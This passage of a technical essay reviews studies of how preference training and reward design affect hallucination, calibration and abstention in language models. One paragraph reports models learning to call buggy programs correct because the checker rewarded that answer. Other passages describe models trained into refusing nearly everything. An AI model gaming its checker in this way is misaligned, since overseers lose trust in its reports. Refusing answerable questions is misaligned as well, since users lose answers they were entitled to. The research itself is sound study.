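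The more false alarms a checker raises, the less human time it saves. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to prioritise items for people to recheck in two datasets of logic translations. This worked because the models rarely flagged a correct translation as wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, only 49.5% of a sample of the models' marks were fully correct. The two findings are compatible, because when errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. If 2% of claims are false and a checker flags all of them along with 2% of the true ones, about half its flags are wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* advises testing the checker on a small verified sample before using it with a new dataset or model. For preference data, that sample should include convincing falsehoods that labellers have already missed, since the checker is meant to catch these.

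## Does preference training add hallucinations or remove them?

In the best-documented early case, preference training reduced false answers. Later measurements suggest that post-training as a whole (everything after pretraining) makes models more confident in the false answers that remain. If preference training removes most hallucinations, missing knowledge may be enough to explain the rest. But if it adds false answers, or makes a model more confident in those it already gave, the training signal is at least partly a cause.

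### Error rate, confidence and abstention

People often confuse three measures. The error rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly. The confidence of its errors is the probability it gave to those wrong answers. Abstention is how often it declines to answer. Training can change one of these without changing another.

Suppose a pretrained model is asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, and it gives Saskatoon a probability of 40% and Regina, the right answer, 35%. If it always writes its most probable answer, it writes Saskatoon. Training that raises Saskatoon to 97% leaves the error rate unchanged, but a filter that discards answers with a probability below 95% would now let this one through. If the model picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the same change raises its error rate from 65% to at least 97%. Training it to reply "I don't know" would remove the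 error without teaching it the right answer.

These probabilities are also different from the confidence a model expresses in words. A model might give Saskatoon a probability of 97% and still write "I think it's Saskatoon". The user doesn't see the probability, which affects them only through what the model writes.

### InstructGPT's mixed results

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labellers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. OpenAI's post introducing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also covers the intermediate model, which had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The table shows the post's figures.

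| Measure | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The TruthfulQA row appears to count answers that are both truthful and informative, since the paper reports that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The post's hallucination rate for InstructGPT, 17.2%, is somewhat lower than the paper's 21%.

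On closed-domain tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the hallucinations, but reinforcement learning brought some back. On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning did not improve the score, while reinforcement learning nearly doubled it. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, which scored slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The commenter who called Goldberg's argument "handwavy" was relying on the closed-domain result. In the paper's chart, the fine-tuned models hallucinated less than both the RLHF models and GPT-3. Another commenter replied that the chart was misleading because it pooled three model sizes. He said the fine-tuned model did better only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and only by a small margin.

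The chart's caption confirms the pooling, but the rest of the reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, which show the fine-tuned models 9.4 points ahead. Those figures are probably pooled too, since the rate for GPT-3 matches the paper's. If the three sizes counted equally and the fine-tuned model led only at the largest, its lead there would be at least 28 points. Even if nearly all the answers came from the largest models, the lead would be over 9 points, on a rate of about 17%. The reply could still be right if the mix of sizes differed between the two kinds of model.

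The chart is weak evidence against Goldberg in any case, because his argument excludes tasks where the model is given a text to work from. On TruthfulQA, where a model has to answer from its own knowledge, the results are consistent with his argument. But TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, which people repeat widely online, so it does not show how the models handled obscure facts.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood. So preference training made these models more likely to abstain, at least when instructed to.

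Preference training also made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. Preference training can evidently teach caution when labellers favour it.

However, hedged answers could still contain fabrications. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer and that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories it offered. But it also invented experts who believe that eating socks helps the brain come out of its altered state.

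### GPT-4's calibration

OpenAI found clearer harm from post-training in its next major model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability the model gave to each option on MMLU multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The average difference was less than 1 percentage point (0.007) before post-training and about 7 points (0.074) afterwards.

The GPT-4 comparison shows that post-training can damage calibration even in a large model. It doesn't show which stage did the damage, because it omits the stages in between. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 gave more wrong answers, since a model can become badly calibrated by becoming more confident in the same choices.

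### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, make the strongest case that post-training adds hallucinations. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each version answered 12,509 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and 9,758 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The prompt asked for only a name, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

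As a measure of confidence, the researchers used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

They counted an answer as confident if this was at least 0.95. The table shows their main results. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of each model's confident answers that were wrong.

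| Model, pretrained → tuned | Accuracy | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of that increase occurred because the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers, including more correct ones, so the last column is more informative. A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers to which it assigns a confidence of 95% or more. All five pretrained models met that standard, but none of the tuned models did.

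Two people checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493 as false statements. When the researchers asked again with random sampling, Mistral-7B repeated its false answer about 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 72%. Comparing two answers from the same model, as Kalai and colleagues did to reduce hallucinations, would miss many errors of this kind.

### Which stage makes models surer

Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Comparing these checkpoints comes closer to testing the separate explanations. The percentages in the second and third columns are shares of all 22,267 questions.

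| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

Preference training, here DPO, made the largest contribution, just under half of the total rise. About a quarter came earlier, from supervised fine-tuning, as one might expect if a model learns to guess by imitating people who know more than it does. The remaining 29% came from training with verifiable rewards, which needs neither rankings nor labellers, so faulty rankings and label errors can't explain the whole rise. The stages also differed in their data and amount of training, so these shares describe Tülu 3 and may not hold for the methods in general.

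A second sequence, based on Mistral-7B, is less regular. Confident errors fell from 0.84% after pretraining to 0.06% after fine-tuning, then rose to 2.99% after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to the fine-tuned model's longer answers. It wrote whole sentences, which can be worded in many ways, and they say this lowered the average token probability. At a cutoff of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the pretrained model's 1,341.

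But length can also make a guess look confident. Suppose one token decides the answer and the model is certain of the others. In a three-token answer, the deciding token needs a probability of 0.95³, or 86%, to reach the cutoff. The DPO model's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, and at that length 12% is enough. Some of its 655 confident errors may therefore be long sentences of predictable words around an uncertain name. The Tülu 3 figures don't have this problem, since the average answer length stayed between about 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage.

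### The effect of the chat format

The tuned models in the main comparison received questions in a chat format, with markers around the user's turn, while the pretrained models received plain text. Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models the questions in plain text, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, plain question |
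|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones. But only 51% of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for LLaMA-3-8B, which doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for the vast majority of it. The conditions also differed slightly, because the plain prompt left out the two worked examples that the pretrained models saw. Post-training may still be responsible for much of the increase that disappeared without the chat format, because it teaches a model how to respond to that format.

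These counts also disagree with the main comparison. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise 35-fold in the main comparison but only tenfold in these counts. For Mistral-7B, the increase is 14-fold in one table and 26-fold in the other. These counts also show a 35-fold increase, but for LLaMA-3-8B, an earlier model than the LLaMA-3.1-8B in the main comparison. Differences between runs or prompts could explain some of these discrepancies.

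The disagreement over accuracy is more serious, because every model became less accurate after tuning in the main comparison, while every model listed in a breakdown by question set became more accurate. Mistral-7B, for example, rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The paper therefore doesn't establish whether post-training raises or lowers the error rate. Its evidence on confidence is firmer, since confident errors increase at least tenfold for every pair in both tables when the tuned model is given the chat format.

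### Putting a ceiling on the score gap

Huang and colleagues blame DPO for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers without limit, so they put a ceiling on it. If d is the gap and M the ceiling, the loss for each comparison becomes

loss = −log σ(min(d, M))

Once d reaches M, making it wider no longer lowers the loss, so that comparison stops affecting the model. The ceiling depends on how uncertain the starting model was about the first token of its answer:

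M = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and V is the number of different tokens the model can write. When the starting model is certain, M is 3.8, which corresponds to a 98% chance that the preferred answer wins. Greater uncertainty lowers this ceiling only slightly. For Mistral-7B, M is 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9 and 2.8 at an entropy of 3.

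Adjusting the ceiling for uncertainty seems to add little to the benefit of having one. In a trial on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, and a version with a fixed ceiling produced 142. Nine versions with an adjustable ceiling each produced between 138 and 143.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct further on 3,000 comparisons and tested it on the full set of questions. After eight passes through the data, ordinary DPO had raised the number of confident errors from 1,615 to 2,409. DPO with the ceiling produced 1,559, which is 35% fewer than ordinary DPO. After ten passes, accuracy was 42.9% with ordinary DPO. With the ceiling it was 47.6%, almost the same as before this training.

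The 35% mostly reflects protection against overtraining. After one pass, ordinary DPO had added only 15 confident errors, and the ceiling made a 2.4% difference. The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model mattered about as much. One pass of ordinary DPO ended with 1,595 confident errors under a strong penalty and 1,701 under a weak one.

The ceiling also left most of the earlier damage in place. Confident errors fell to 1,480 after ten passes, but the pretrained Mistral-7B had made fewer than 100. Huang and colleagues note that 1,480 is below the count for what they call the base checkpoint, which was the instruction-tuned model. Average calibration error also kept growing under the ceiling, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten.

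### What happens when the model may abstain

The main tests asked for a name and did not invite the models to abstain. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues told tuned models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. Half the questions for each model were ones it had previously answered confidently and correctly, and half were ones it had answered confidently but incorrectly.

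Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B changed little, losing 8% and 5% of their confident errors. Qwen3-8B lost 75% of its confident errors, but also 35% of its confident right answers. The researchers set this result aside because they required any remedy to keep at least 97% of right answers. This rule is strict, and whether it makes sense depends on how much harm an error does.

In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B gave 5,140 confident right answers and 1,768 confident wrong ones. If the instruction had the same effect there, it would remove about 1,320 wrong answers and 1,790 right ones. Abstaining would then be worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 1.35 times the gain from a right one, which corresponds to an answer threshold of 58%.

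Qwen3-8B gave each of these false answers a probability of at least 95% when asked for a name, but withdrew most of them when the prompt allowed it to. Token probabilities are therefore limited as evidence, because they reflected the request for a name as well as the model's confidence in the fact. Other chat models may behave differently, and some already abstain often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA.

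## Do hallucinations persist with exact labels, and fall when errors cost more?

Training with verifiable rewards involves no labellers, so it can test the label-error explanation separately from the penalty explanation. If labellers' errors were the main cause of hallucination, this training should remove most of it. But the usual reward is binary, so a wrong guess still scores no lower than an abstention. If the size of the penalty is what matters, models should keep guessing under a binary reward and guess less once errors score lower than abstentions, even with the same labels.

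The test can't show whether rankings cause the wrong penalty in ordinary preference training, because a binary reward sets the wrong penalty without any ranking.

### Hallucination under binary rewards

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six ordinary chat models with six related reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning models hallucinated far more on all three benchmarks, but only two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four had learned to imitate R1's written reasoning, so their errors might come from copying a model that knows more, as Schulman would have predicted. One of the benchmarks also asks the model to pick the correct answer from two options, which tests its judgment more than its tendency to invent things.

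Li and Ng also give a mathematical reason why binary rewards can leave a false answer in place. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question gets a reward of 0 every time. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score better than others, and here none does, so training doesn't push the model toward a different answer. Even if the model is right 1% of the time, the reward is very noisy, with a standard deviation about ten times its average. This argument is better at explaining why training may fail to remove a false answer than why it would add one.

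Other evidence is mixed. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, contrasts Li and Ng's result with a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues. In that study, training with both supervised fine-tuning and verifiable rewards reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues cite the same study and OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini to support the view that reasoning models hallucinate more. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which reasoning training often made models worse at abstaining.

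Comparing finished models can't settle this question because they differ in too many ways. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *KARL*. They trained two open chat models with a binary reward on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. A larger language model compared each answer with a reference answer, so the labels were close to exact. The table shows the results on new questions from Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the models had not trained on.

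| Model and test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 38.7% → 56.3% | 55.3% → 43.7% | 6.0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | 55.8% → 66.0% | 43.9% → 34.0% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 23.0% → 37.0% | 44.5% → 63.0% | 32.5% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BioASQ | 43.2% → 60.7% | 35.0% → 39.3% | 21.8% → 0% |

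Both models became more accurate and stopped abstaining. Llama had rarely abstained, so the gain in accuracy reduced its errors. Qwen had abstained on a third of the search queries, and its errors increased because many of those abstentions became wrong guesses. The effect of a binary reward on the error rate depends on how often the model abstained before training, which may explain some of the conflict in the literature.

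Either way, hallucination persists with nearly exact labels. After training, both models gave a false answer to every question they couldn't answer correctly.

### TruthRL: the same labels with a different penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same two models with a binary and a ternary reward. Both rewards give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for an abstention, while the ternary reward gives 0.

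They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. Under the binary reward both score −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the ternary reward the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead contains an abstention and a right answer, the abstention's advantage is −1. The ternary reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model gets right.

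The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions. Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents, and always prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the abstention rate calculated as the remainder.

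| Model and setting | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no documents | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
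| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with documents | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Ternary | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The ternary models made 61% to 82% fewer errors than the binary ones, but their share of right answers was also 6 to 10 points lower. This is the clearest evidence so far for the penalty explanation, because the two versions differ only in the reward for abstaining.

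Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents. When a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, each reward for abstaining corresponds to a different confidence threshold for answering.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
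| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Errors fall each time the threshold rises, as the threshold formula predicts. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% cut right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers the model stopped giving had been right. That is within the expected range, because a model that maximizes its reward should drop only the answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

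Wei and colleagues nonetheless consider the model in the last row too quick to abstain, because they score every model by subtracting one point per error. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty should be three points. With that penalty, the model in the last row scores 3.1 and the one above it scores −1.6, so the higher reward for abstaining produced the better model for a user who wants that much caution.

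*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, where modest positive rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers with a limited drop in correct ones.

The effect also appears in larger models but is smaller. On the same four benchmarks, ternary training reduced Llama 3.3 70B's error rate from 28.6% to 21.0%, and the model still answered about 51% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, about 65%, but made errors on 28.3%.

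### When models abstain too much

Gao and colleagues repeated the ternary training on Natural Questions and got more cautious models. Llama abstained on 53.6% of the questions and Qwen on 83.0%. Qwen's right answers fell from 23.0% before training to 11.9%. The models also became more cautious on other subjects. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Llama abstained on 28.1%, and its right answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

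They trace this to the start of training, when many groups contain abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones. Abstentions get a positive advantage in all these groups, so the model quickly learns to abstain more. In one set-up it came to abstain on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". The opposite failure is Li and Ng's model that always gives the same wrong answer.

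A single fixed reward can also make a model refuse nearly everything. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths with a reward for right answers and a smaller one for "I don't know". When the model answered, it was right about 70% of the time. In this test and six similarly structured ones, no run collapsed into refusal when the model's average success rate before training was above the answer threshold. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, the model ended every maths run answering at most a fifth of the problems. It could probably have solved many of those it declined.

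Gao and colleagues address this by making the reward depend on what the model can do. If at least one answer in a group is right, they treat the question as solvable and score an abstention as badly as an error. If none is right, an abstention gets +1 and an error gets −1. They train in two stages, applying a plain binary reward to half of the data in the first stage so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain.

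On Natural Questions, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly with the new method, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ternary reward. Qwen answered 26.3% correctly and 24.2% incorrectly, compared with 11.9% and 5.1%. If each error loses one point, the new method scores higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, but lower for Qwen on Natural Questions.

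Part of the difference comes from a lower answer threshold. Suppose the model writes eight answers per question, each with a probability p of being right. For any one of them, answering pays better than abstaining when

p > (1 − p)⁷

where the right-hand side is the chance that the other seven are all wrong. The two sides are equal at about 20%. The method therefore encourages guesses that are wrong almost four times out of five, which suits a user who cares about getting answers more than one who wants to avoid errors.

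*Abstain-R1 (2026)* goes further in the same direction. For maths problems with a solution, it gives 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For problems with no solution, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 with a correct clarification. A model that has no idea how to solve a problem and can't offer a clarification therefore scores better on average by guessing, unless it is at least 77% sure that no solution exists. This scoring discourages needless refusals, but it treats hard questions very differently from unanswerable ones.

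Training can also eliminate abstentions permanently. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped saying "I don't know". The second stage rewarded abstention, but the model never abstained, so there was nothing to reward. It ended with 44.5% wrong answers and no abstentions. A better penalty may therefore have no effect if it is applied late in training.

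### RLCR: rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues take a different approach, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model always answers, but also states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. A right answer given with full confidence scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, while any answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

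If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model scores highest when it states its true chance of being right. A model that is right 30% of the time on a class of questions scores 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.40 if it states 100%. The first term, p², grows with p, so the model also scores higher when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

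Some scores that reward honest confidence lack this second property. With the logarithmic score, for example, the reward would add ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest 30% guess would then average about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, which is better than the average for any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalties are bounded.

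They tested the method on the pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with some of the supporting paragraphs removed so that the evidence was often incomplete, and another on 15,000 maths problems. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training questions | Reward | Right, same subject | Calibration error | Right, other subjects | Calibration error |
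|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The binary model trained on HotpotQA was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get if it claimed to be 100% sure of everything. The same holds on the other subjects. The binary reward reduced the calibration error on the training subject, but only because accuracy rose slightly toward the stated confidence.

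RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers only told the binary model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar subjects, where stated confidence was still off by 21 to 25 points on average. A variant that first imitated written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was better calibrated after maths training, with a calibration error of 0.18 on other subjects. However, its accuracy on those subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the original model's.

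RLCR does not by itself reduce the number of wrong answers. If a model gives a wrong date with a stated confidence of 20%, it is no longer presenting the date as fact, so the error isn't a hallucination in the usual sense. But someone still has to read the confidence figure and decide whether to rely on the date.

### A confidence target in the question

A fixed penalty suits only one kind of user. *Honesty over Accuracy (2025)* suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would put the answer thresholds at 50% and 99% confidence. Training a separate model for each would be expensive. Kalai and colleagues had proposed stating the threshold in the question instead, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning (2025)* tried to train a model that way, with the same penalty of t/(1 − t) for a threshold t. But the model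 refused and hallucinated about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that GRPO itself was cancelling out the size of the penalty in most groups. In a group of eight responses with two abstentions and six errors, dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of 1.73 and each error −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

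Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group average but leaves out the division. Large penalties then cause a new problem, because the penalty is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%, so a few cautious questions can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by a factor that shrinks as the target rises:

right answer: (1 − t)ᶜ  wrong answer: −t(1 − t)ᶜ⁻¹  abstention: 0

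The ratio of the penalty to the gain is still t/(1 − t), so the threshold stays at t for any value of c. During training, c rises from 0 to 1. The model first learns from large differences between targets, then trains more stably with smaller ones.

He and colleagues trained two pretrained Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions, then tested the models on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% target, but a model trained with the earlier method hardly changed as the target rose. When He and colleagues put the division back into their own method, the target stopped having an effect, which supports their diagnosis.

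There was little loss of ability. When required to answer everything, the larger model got 64.1% of all the test questions right, compared with 64.0% for a model trained with a binary reward. In competition maths, where the researchers tested targets up to 95%, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the target rose.

RLEC and RLCR are closely related. Suppose a user discards any answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold t, and scores each remaining answer 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. He and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward is twice this score averaged over all thresholds. RLCR therefore trains for users with every threshold at once, while RLEC trains for the user who wrote the prompt. Neither method is clearly better. On a similar score over all questions, RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC did better with the larger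 one (0.261 against 0.236).

### Errors that remain under the right penalty

RLEC helped least with obscure facts. Pooled over all eight benchmarks, the larger model's accuracy fell short of the target by 0.1 points on average. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short questions about little-known facts, it fell short by 36.8 points, compared with 37.2 after binary training. On AA-Omniscience, it fell short by 20.9 points, compared with 26.5 after binary training.

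The model became more cautious on SimpleQA Verified. Its average score rose from −0.309 after binary training to −0.132, mainly because it attempted fewer questions, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0. The answers it still gave were hardly more accurate than before, so it was not good at identifying the few questions it could answer. When it had to answer every question, it got only about 8% right. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, which limits what confidence training can achieve.

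TruthRL showed a similar problem on MuSiQue, the hardest of its four benchmarks. Without documents, Llama answered about 24% of the questions and got only a third of those right, although its reward made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 50%. On CRAG, its training benchmark, about 70% of its answers were right. The learned caution transferred well to grade-school maths, where the version of Llama trained with documents cut its errors from 16.3% to 12.7% and gave slightly more right answers.

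A correct penalty removes many wrong answers, but how many depends on whether the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

### What these experiments leave open about human feedback

None of these experiments varies only the share of label errors in a preference-trained chat model. They show that hallucination can persist without labelling errors, but not that labelling errors contribute little in ordinary RLHF. The models in TruthRL and KARL were also finished chat models, so they already had habits from earlier training. The RLCR experiments are less affected by this because they began with a pretrained model. After binary training, its stated confidence was near certainty, even though no labeller had rewarded confident answers.

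One experiment in TruthRL comes close to preference training with exact labels. Wei and colleagues used a checker to build preference pairs for DPO. If a model failed a question in all 256 attempts, they ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Otherwise they ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Llama's average error rate with documents fell from 54.1% to 51.1% after this training. When they rebuilt the pairs from the model's latest answers and trained again, the rate fell to 31.7% after three rounds but rose to 42.8% after a fourth. With the ternary reward, the rate was 18.8%.

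Accurate comparisons were therefore not enough. These comparisons never paired an abstention with a right answer, and they included no abstentions on questions that the model sometimes got right, so they couldn't teach a threshold for answering those questions. DPO differs from GRPO in other ways as well. The result is consistent with the penalty explanation but doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

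Another TruthRL experiment did change the quality of the labels. Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based check, which probably rejected right answers worded differently from the reference. The trained model then abstained on about 96% of the questions and gave almost no right answers. Label errors can evidently have a large effect, but these errors made the model too cautious. Human labellers make the opposite mistake when they accept convincing falsehoods.

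In a case nearer to that one, Bottman and Oblomkov asked two models whether short programs were correct. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, as though the checker had missed every bug. When this fixed reward was too high relative to the reward for finding a bug, the models learned to call buggy programs correct. Raising the reward for finding bugs prevented this, but at three times the break-even level, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

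This supports the idea that a model will learn to make false claims that its checker can't catch. It also shows that developers can compensate for the checker's misses, within limits, by changing the rewards. The experiment varied the size of the rewards but not the share of bugs the checker missed. To measure how much hallucination label errors add in RLHF, researchers would need to train the same chat model on several copies of one preference dataset. Each copy would have a different known share of false answers marked as better, but the same mix of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

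## Can the model tell when it does not know?

Better penalties and cleaner labels can teach a model to abstain on the questions it would get wrong only if it has an internal signal that separates them from the questions it can answer. Suppose a model would get 400 of 1,000 questions right, and scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining. Without a signal, it can only treat every question as having a 40% chance of a right answer. Answering them all scores −200, answering a random half scores −100 on average, and abstaining on everything scores 0, so the reward can only teach the model to stop answering.

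A model with a rough yes-or-no signal might answer 80% of the questions it would get right and 30% of those it would get wrong. That gives 320 right answers and 180 wrong ones, for a score of 140 when each wrong answer loses 1 point. At a penalty of 3 points, the same answers score −220, so the model should again abstain on everything. Answering would beat abstaining at that penalty only if the signal let through right answers at more than 4.5 times the rate of wrong ones, and here the ratio is about 2.7.

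If models have a strong signal of when they do not know something, most of the remaining hallucinations are failures to use it, and a wrong penalty or bad labels would produce such failures. If the signal is weak, missing knowledge explains more of the hallucinations, and better rewards can remove errors only by making models withhold many right answers too.

### Asking the model

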